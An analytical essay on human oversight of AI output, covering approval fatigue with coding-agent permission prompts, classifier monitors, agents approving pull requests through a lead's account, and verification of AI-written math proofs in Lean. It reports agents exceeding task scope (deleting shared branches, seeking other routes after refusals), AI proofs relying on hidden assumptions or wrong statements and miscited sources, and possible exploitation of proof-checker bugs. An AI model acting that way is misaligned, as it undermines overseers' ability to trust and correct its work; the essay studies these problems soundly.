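Companies that sell review tools publish more dramatic comparisons. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* cites a press release in which CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, reports that AI-written code produces about 1.7 times more issues than human code. The ratio may be accurate for the code CodeRabbit examined, but the company benefits if customers worry about AI-written code, and an "issue" can be anything from an awkward name to a leak of customer data. The ratio also doesn't measure how many of the issues a human reviewer would have caught.

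Counting the defects that escape review can't distinguish a rise in defects from a fall in detection, because both increase the count. If 1,000 changes contain 100 defects and reviewers find 60% of them, 40 escape.

| Situation | Defects present | Detection rate | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 1.7 times as many defects | 170 | 60% | 68 |
| Weaker detection | 100 | 32% | 68 |

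Customers would run into 68 defects either way. In the first case, the reviewers are doing as well as before, so the team needs a better agent or better automatic tests. In the second, the code is no worse than before, so the team has to give its reviewers more time or better ways to find the risky parts.

Merge decisions are ambiguous in the same way. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that projects merged 64% to 68% of agent-written pull requests, depending on the stage of the project, compared with about 85% of human-written ones. Reviewers may be rejecting a lot of bad work, and so catching more defects than the experiments suggest. But people also open agent-written pull requests as trials and then abandon them. One developer who closed a pull request from Codex wrote that it "did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot". That developer found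 the problems, but mostly by trying to finish the work, which takes far longer than reading it.

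## When do people approve without checking?

The programmers in these experiments had several minutes to examine one short function. At work, much checking is a long series of small decisions, and the right answer to nearly all of them is yes. Permission prompts from coding agents, which developers answer with a keypress, are the clearest example. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

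Psychologists studied similar work long before coding agents existed. Plant operators watched control panels for faults that rarely occurred, and baggage screeners searched thousands of X-ray images for a weapon.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Her evidence came from "vigilance" experiments, which began with the psychologist Norman Mackworth. He had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step.

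Unlike a silent dial, a permission prompt forces the developer to respond, but people can respond without paying attention. Bainbridge noted that plants often made operators keep a written log so that they would watch the instruments, but that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Pressing a key to approve a prompt takes even less thought than copying a number.

She also argued that operators stop monitoring a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, which psychologists call complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A developer thinking about the product while an agent asks for permissions is in that position. "Complacency" may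 be an unfair word, since ignoring a machine that is nearly always right leaves more attention for work that needs it.

Bainbridge's most serious objection was that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer works faster and takes more into account than the operator can, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. People can judge only in general terms whether the results look acceptable. She was writing about process plants and aircraft, whose controllers followed fixed rules. Coding agents are less predictable, but they also produce commands faster than most people can work out what the commands do.

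### Rare targets

The less often something appears, the more likely people are to miss it. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers search images somewhat like those from an airport baggage scanner. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among photographs of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table shows the share of targets people missed.

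| Share of images with a target | Wolfe and colleagues | Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | not tested | 31% | 10% |
| 1% | 30% | not tested | not tested |

Wolfe proposed that each correct "nothing here" leads people to end the next search a little sooner, until they give up before they would normally have found a target. Fleck and Mitroff thought that people had often seen the target but pressed the usual key out of habit. When targets were rarest, the group with the correction key missed 27% of them at first and 10% after corrections. The remaining rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but with only ten people in the group, a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

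If Fleck and Mitroff are right, it matters a lot whether an approval can be taken back. A reviewer who approves a pull request and then reconsiders may still have time to stop the merge, but a command that deletes files runs as soon as the developer approves it.

Habitual key presses can't be the whole explanation, though, because radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Fleck and Mitroff expected radiologists to avoid this effect because they spend 30 to 90 seconds on each image. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this by adding 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of a hospital's breast-screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. When six radiologists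 later read the same 100 cases in a session where cancer was common, they missed 12%.

Detection gets worse at even lower frequencies. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of trials from a phone game called Airport Scanner. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of that gap may exist because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

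*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people's minds wander more often when targets are rare, and that people miss targets while their minds are wandering.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on the answers, helped, but they also made people report more targets that weren't there. The failure of paired searching suggests that companies may not be able to fix careless approval by adding a second approver.

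None of these experiments involved reading commands. A prompt contains one line to judge rather than a cluttered image to search, so the miss rates won't be exactly the same. The experiments still give good reason to expect that people will approve a dangerous command that follows a long run of harmless ones.

### One dangerous command in each session

To test whether people approve commands without checking them, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing harmful ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

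Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind its "auto mode", an AI system that decides whether to allow each of the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

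| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could have vetoed a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They caught 6, perhaps because the commands that get past the classifier also tend to look innocent to people.

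Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the research on vigilance, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose at random when to show that command. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so some of the decline may be due to a larger share of fast clickers in the later group rather than to fatigue.

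There are also good reasons to be cautious about the 13.6%. Anthropic published the study to justify its upcoming switch to auto mode as the default for most of its individual and team subscribers. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk. A tester could have read the command, understood that it would wipe a disposable machine, and approved it because that was the fastest way to finish. The experiment measured whether testers blocked the command, so it may understate how often they noticed the danger.

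The comparison may also make the classifier look better than it is. Anthropic chose the commands, and it reports no figures from the experiment on how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe ones. A system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by agents used by Anthropic employees. But that version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

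But the gap is so wide that these objections probably don't reverse the result. Even if developers were three times as careful with their own projects as the testers were in the study, they would block only about 41% of such commands. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, accepts that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still let 11% through. He wants independent verification of a separate claim, that auto mode defends agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

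Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

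Anthropic's announcement begins its argument with the fact that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company infers that many users click by reflex. The approval rate alone is almost no evidence for this, though it may well be true.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never looks will approve 100%. People also refuse safe commands, for example because they have changed their mind about the task. The table shows four imaginary developers who each get 1,000 prompts.

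| Developer | The dangerous command | Safe commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, refuses only danger | Blocked | 0 | 99.9% |
| Reads nothing | Approved | 0 | 100% |
| Reads everything, also refuses unhelpful commands | Blocked | 29 | 97% |
| Refuses some unhelpful commands, misses the danger | Approved | 30 | 97% |

The last two developers have the same approval rate, though one is careful and the other let the dangerous command through. A 97% approval rate means 30 refusals per 1,000 commands, and if danger is this rare, at least 29 of them have nothing to do with danger. The rate was 93% in Anthropic's earlier post. The rise since then could mean that users have become less attentive or that the agent proposes fewer bad commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, also warns that repeated approval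 may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

Settings are more revealing, because people who turn off the prompts have clearly stopped checking. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had created a rule that allowed any, or almost any, shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. The 97% figure covers only the prompts that people still received.

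Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. These included running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. A developer can therefore read every changed line and still approve the agent's commands without checking them, even though a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

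Respondents who knew about the risks were not more careful. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more without close review. The percentages are rough because they are self-reported and the sample was not random, but they still make it doubtful that a warning or a training course would change much.

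The prompt may also give the user little to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user approval played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the request (some reports fall into both groups). One prompt was for the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. A developer would have to read the file to check that request, and do the same for each similar one.

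### Plans and commands

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

As with the 97%, the 39% rejection rate doesn't show how many bad plans people catch. Rejecting a plan may just be the normal way to ask for a change, and plans probably need changing more often than commands need blocking. But people who pressed "yes" by reflex would not reject 39% of plans, so users must be giving plans at least some thought.

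A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the developer is the best judge of whether that is what they wanted. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, notes that products attach their most informative displays to plans and file edits, while most prompts show a raw command on a single line. Wu and colleagues found a similar division in why developers step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

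It therefore seems sensible for people to decide what the agent should do and where it must stop, and to leave most individual commands to an automatic check. This is close to Bainbridge's view that a person can judge a fast machine only at a general level. Some experienced users already work roughly this way. They approve fewer individual steps than newer users but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

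But approving a plan doesn't prevent a harmful step. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are lines of work in the code's history. The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A plan to delete old branches would have looked fine. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that agents can stay within all their permissions and still exceed the scope of a task, and that they tend to look for another route after a refusal.

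Users could also start approving plans without checking them, as they do with commands. They may read plans carefully partly because plans are so often wrong. If agents improve until users need to reject only 3% of plans, the research on rare targets suggests that users will start missing the bad ones.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems customers are using) themselves, even though people missed 86% of dangerous commands in one experiment. The experiment did not test engineers who get two such requests a week about a system they run, and their position is very different from that of a paid tester at the fiftieth prompt. Part of the case for automating routine approvals is that the remaining requests might be few enough for someone to read.

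### When an agent uses a person's account

At the company with the AI mandate, when reviewers approved a change without commenting, it was unclear whether they had read it. Approval records can be even less informative when agents use people's accounts, because it may be unclear whether a person made the decision at all.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a case at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. Manji is the technical lead of its three-person engineering team. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a business protects its clients' data, and planned to show the auditor that someone other than the author had approved every change. Manji was running many Claude Code sessions at once, and they acted on GitHub through his login.

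From October 3 to October 16, 2026, the team merged 263 pull requests into its main codebase, not counting automatic updates. Each had passed the required tests and had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, a marker on the change showed that an agent had also worked on it, yet GitHub's record shows one person checking another's work.

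Some of the approvals for the 71 changes passed on a decision Manji had made, and he left others to the agents. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell them apart. Agents also contribute to the approvals from engineers' accounts. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, and the engineer then checks their findings and decides.

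Work can also change after a reviewer approves it. On October 14, agents had prepared a chain of eight pull requests, each built on the one below it. An engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. An agent then merged the top seven downwards, one into the next, in 58 seconds. Each merge added new material to the pull request below, which made that request's approval outdated. Six of the seven merges went ahead on these outdated approvals, before the required tests had started on the new versions.

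No harm came of it. The tests later passed, and the company's rule didn't cover merges between unfinished pieces of work. When the combined change of 1,325 lines reached the main codebase, GitHub cancelled the old approval and the engineer had to approve again. But in the history, six of the technical lead's seven merges have approvals for something other than what was merged.

When outdated approvals are cancelled, reviewers have to approve the work again. Between September 28 and October 16, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the work had changed, affecting a quarter of the team's pull requests. Reviewers approved all but one of those again before the merge. One engineer said that re-approving a change that had only been brought up to date took "close to zero effort". That is reasonable when nothing important has changed, but it also gets reviewers used to approving without looking,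 and these approvals look the same as the original ones in the record.

Reviewers' conditions can also get lost. The same engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix.

The study covers one small company over a few weeks, and its author directed the agents, managed the engineers he surveyed and chose which incidents to describe. It can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that a rule requiring a second person's approval can appear to work perfectly while agents supply some of the approvals. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting approvals only from accounts that no agent can use. An auditor could then tell that a person had approved the change, but not whether that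 person had read it.

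## Can mathematicians and journals check AI-generated papers?

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on GitHub. An unreleased AI model had produced them, and together they claimed progress on 372 open problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

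According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. It reported on 372 of them, claiming full solutions to 63% and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and his co-authors very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. Fourteen proofs had already needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics.

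About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a formal language for machine-checked proofs, according to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The post is by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code. This is weak evidence that machine checking keeps errors out, because a single mistake caused all three to fail.

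People have checked much less than the 45% suggests. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people still had not run the necessary tests systematically, although he had no reason to think any would fail.

### Who pays for the reading?

In mid-October, news spread that OpenAI would spend $5 million to have mathematicians read AI-generated papers. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented this as a response to mathematicians' anger. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) calculated that this was about $7,000 per paper, enough for perhaps seven days of an expert's time at consultants' rates.

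The Simons Foundation (2026), which funds mathematics and science, announced the money on October 15. It described a $15 million set of initiatives to help mathematicians deal with the rapid rise of AI in their field, a broader purpose than reading OpenAI's manuscripts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the foundation are providing the $15 million "in combined funding and resources", with $5 million from OpenAI. Some of that may not be cash, and some may pay for reading other AI-written work, so $7,000 per paper is only a rough estimate.

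### A day and a half per proof

The best measure of the effort needed to check AI-written proofs comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten such problems to four AI systems and got 39 solutions of up to twelve pages each. They recruited 30 experts, three for each problem, to grade the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Each solution received two or three reports.

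The experts met at Harvard for two days in June. If they did all their reading there, they spent a combined 60 days on the review, or about a day and a half per solution. Each of the 39 solutions received two or three reports, for a total of 78 to 117, so each report would have taken roughly half to three quarters of a day. These estimates exclude the time editors spent combining the reports into a single verdict on each solution.

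The experts had advantages that few journal referees have. Each expert read several solutions to the same problem, so they had to learn the background only once, and they could ask the other experts in the room to clarify a mathematical point.

For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. For two more, the best solutions needed major repairs, and no system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, in metric geometry. Grading required judgement, and some referees asked where the boundaries between grades lay. The editors suggested treating the repair of a gap as a minor revision if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to check the fix.

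The referees' reports also show why AI-written proofs are tiring to check. The solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" without stating them. A referee could therefore spend hours confirming pages of correct algebra when the gap is in one short sentence. The referee has to notice that part of the argument is missing, like the permission check in the export-button example.

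Some solutions cited papers that did not contain the results attributed to them, even though the academic teams had built citation checks into their systems. Software can easily confirm that a cited paper exists, but confirming that it proves the claim usually requires reading it. Several solutions to one problem borrowed phrasing, terminology and labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author but did not cite it. The First Proof team wrote that it would have flagged this as plagiarism in a human's work.

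OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days to check at a day and a half each, or nearly five years for one person working full time. They would take about 22 years at theHigherGeometer's seven days each. The true figure could be higher, since those manuscripts had no twelve-page limit. Five million dollars would pay for a lot of this time, but finding referees may be harder than finding the money, because few people can referee a paper on a specialized question and most of them already have research and teaching to do.

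Famous results get far more attention. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Mentat's *The redemption proof* reports that nine mathematicians received the model's counterexample, and that one of them, Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard archive of Erdős's problems, is named as an author on a paper verifying it. By late June Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, had guided ChatGPT to produce a complete formal version.

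Assigning nine experts to each of the 372 problems, as in the unit-distance check, would take more than 3,300 assignments. That check was unusual because many people wanted to know whether an 80-year-old conjecture was false. For most of the 722 manuscripts, the few people able to check them may not be very curious about the answer.

### What Lean checks

With a machine-checked proof, people don't have to check each step themselves, which is the work that took the First Proof referees so long. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) says that a proof that passes and uses no unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the checker is wrong.

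AI models sometimes add such assumptions. Lean has a placeholder that lets an author assume a result and prove it later. The same paper describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs, all from one AI model on one benchmark, because they relied on this placeholder. Added assumptions are easy to catch because Lean can list every assumption a proof depends on.

It is harder to establish that the formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The table also includes an invented mistake in the other direction.

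| Condition on *a*, *b* and *c* | What the statement amounts to | Can a proof pass? |
|---|---|---|
| None, so zero is allowed | False | No |
| All greater than zero | Fermat's Last Theorem | Yes, after enormous work |
| All greater than zero, and *c* no larger than *a* | Trivially true, because *aⁿ* is already at least *cⁿ* | Yes, in a line or two |

The mistake in the top row does no lasting harm because nobody can finish the proof. The mistake in the bottom row is a silent defect, since the code compiles, the kernel accepts it, and the list of assumptions shows no problem. Only someone who reads the statement and knows what Fermat claimed will notice that the proof has no bearing on the real theorem.

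Someone who knows Lean can usually read the statement quickly. According to Xena, 290 theorems in OpenAI's release come with Lean code, but for about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, while the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

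Some statements also depend on many definitions. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to state the theorem are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated Lean. One person would need 28 hours to read them at 200 lines an hour, the pace at which developers in Kemerer and Paulk's study caught about half of their own defects. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups carefully. He considers Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

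### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

People can check the statement of a conjecture before anyone proves it, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof written with Claude, consisting of more than 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. A person reading 200 lines an hour would have needed about 43 working years to read it.

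Other people verified the proof in about a day. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how they rebuilt it on their own machines, listed its assumptions and ran it through several independently written checkers. The next day, two organizations that support Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

They could do this so quickly because Alpöge had proved Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, which experts had written and examined years earlier. Those experts had found a subtle problem. The zeta function has no value at the number 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere. If that arbitrary value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with mathematics. Two mathematicians showed that the value was about −0.98, and the current statement excludes 1.

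Fukui argues that these experts were the real referees of Alpöge's theorem. That seems right, and it is encouraging for human review capacity, because one careful review of a statement covers every later attempt to prove it. This approach works best for famous problems whose definitions are already in a trusted library. Most papers introduce their own statements, and often their own definitions, so someone has to check these after each paper arrives. Fukui recommends more scrutiny when whoever produced the proof also chose the formal statement.

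### Errors in human proofs

Human refereeing gives less certainty than people outside mathematics tend to assume. When Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, a panel of referees spent years checking the proof and reportedly said they were only "99% certain" it was correct. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to formalize the proof.

Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician, discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong. He thought such errors survive because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail, and he spent his last years working on foundations for computer-checked mathematics.

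Some published proofs are too long for any one referee to check. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but one case remained open until 2004, when two of them settled it in a proof of more than 1,200 pages. The original proof of the classification spans hundreds of articles, and no referee read all of it.

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, found a serious gap in his work by formalizing it. He had submitted a paper of about 60 pages claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for the error, saying that proofs of this problem almost always contain one, that it is hard to find in a long paper, and that few number theorists would agree to search. The reviewer advised him to formalize the argument in Lean with help from AI coding agents.

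Fukui spent months doing so, and one step failed. His manuscript had argued, in effect, that because a certain polynomial is not a perfect square, its values are never perfect squares. That does not follow. For example, *t*² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at *t* = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. A referee would have pointed to the faulty passage, but Fukui found the gap himself when Lean required him to write down the missing claim as a separate assumption and he saw that nothing in his paper proved it.

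### Is it new, and does anyone understand it?

A correct proof may already be in the literature. In October 2025 OpenAI claimed that its model had solved ten open problems from Erdős's list, and Bloom pointed out within days that the model had found solutions already published by other people. Lean would not have helped, because it checks only whether a proof is correct. Checking for novelty takes a literature search and usually someone who knows the field well enough to recognize an old result in different notation.

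Understanding takes much longer. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the proof he released. Three days after the certification, three mathematicians proposed a large public collaboration, partly to write a proof that people can read. A version about 150 times shorter, at roughly 113,000 lines, appeared the next day. A 265-page guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but does not prove them.

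Some mathematicians want to understand a result before they say they know it is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, writes that he believes claims verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He would not say he knew OpenAI's results were true until he had studied them and convinced himself. By that standard, 722 manuscripts require a great deal of work even if all of them are correct.

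### DeMillo and Lipton's objection

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, two computer scientists, have doubted the value of machine-checked proofs for almost fifty years. In a 1979 paper with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read the proof, criticize it, simplify it and use it. They said nobody would do this with long, unreadable mechanical proofs. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's release, which they call "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem".

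An AI model that translates an open problem into Lean can make a mistake about what its terms include, and then give a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Mathematicians had similar trouble with definitions in the case of Euler's formula. Under Euler's formula, the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula covers.

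Buzzard makes much the same point, but that doesn't make checking hopeless. Someone who doubts a machine-checked proof needs to read only the statement and its definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, that means reading about 5,600 lines instead of more than 250,000. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that for truly interesting theorems, disputes over definitions will never end and formal provers will always report failure, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis contradicts this.

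They also ask how proof checkers are themselves checked. In 2026, AI tools found several bugs in Lean's kernel, which checks proofs. DeMillo and Lipton describe invalid proofs that the kernel accepted, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. An independent checker also missed the errors. DeMillo and Lipton warn that one false result in a shared library would make it possible to prove any statement, since anything follows from a contradiction.

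De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced that Lean users could recheck a proof with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, so ordinary programming mistakes in the kernel cannot let a contradiction through. The guarantee isn't absolute, because the official kernel checked that consistency proof, and the compiler could still have bugs. Since the same compiler bug is unlikely to exist in two languages, Lean's developers also had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.

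These checkers are also fast. Con-leche rechecks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. If someone finds a bug in a kernel, anyone can fix it and recheck the whole library, whereas nobody can reread the published literature whenever a referee turns out to have been careless. Breitner, who created con-leche, adds in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. That makes unprompted exploits less of a worry, but someone who wanted to fake a proof could still ask an agent to exploit a bug.

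Finally, DeMillo and Lipton question the use of a correct proof that nobody can read. In their view, such a proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. Hales (2026) disagrees about what matters. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, he says he values the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilization. An engineer who relies on a theorem may need to know only that it is true.

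But the best reply is probably Fukui's, although he was answering the 1979 paper and not the new one. He points out that journals ask referees to judge four things at once: whether the argument is correct, whether it proves what the author claims, whether it matters and whether others can understand it. A kernel fully checks the first and helps with the second, so people can spend their time on the other two, starting from a theorem they know to be true. The social process DeMillo and Lipton value began for the Riemann hypothesis within days, after the machine check and partly because of it.

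This reply is convincing for a theorem that everybody cares about, but much less so for the other several hundred. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) notes that the number of certified claims no longer depends on how many people are willing to produce them, while people still have to judge which claims matter. DeMillo and Lipton are probably wrong to doubt that machines can establish correctness, but right that a flood of correct and unread results uses up attention without adding much to what mathematicians know.

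### More papers than referees

Even before AI, journals did not check every proof. Fukui collects evidence of this, including the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson's view that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Editors of leading journals said in interviews that they first ask for quick opinions on a paper's importance, and that the later check for correctness is slow and never guarantees that the paper is right. Referees did find the gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but they were some of the best experts available, and the whole profession was waiting for their answer.

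An editor can ask authors to do more of the checking, as Fukui's reviewer did. This has become practical for many mathematicians. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes how he verifies his own research and links to instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow. An author may find a gap in a proof while formalizing it, before taking up anyone else's time, and a referee who receives a paper with a complete formal proof can concentrate on the statement and the ideas.

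Mathlib lacks the definitions that some fields of mathematics need. Stating the Hodge conjecture formally, for example, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of new code. Most sciences can't use formal verification at all, because whether a finding is correct depends on data and measurement as well as argument.

The increase in volume first affects preprint servers, where researchers post papers before journals review them. The largest, arXiv, limited each submitter to two papers a month from October 1, 2026, and called the limit a stopgap in response to AI.

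Most researchers presumably never posted three papers in a month, so the limit of two affects only a small group. It won't stop the growth if many people are each writing one more paper than they used to.

Moderators on a preprint server decide whether a paper belongs there but don't check whether it is correct, which would take far more work. Suppose 10,000 papers arrive in a month (an invented figure) and each receives two referee reports. If each report takes half a day, which seems to be the low end for the First Proof reports, refereeing them all would take 10,000 days of expert work, or nearly 500 people working full time for the month. In practice, many preprints never reach a journal, and others go to several in turn.

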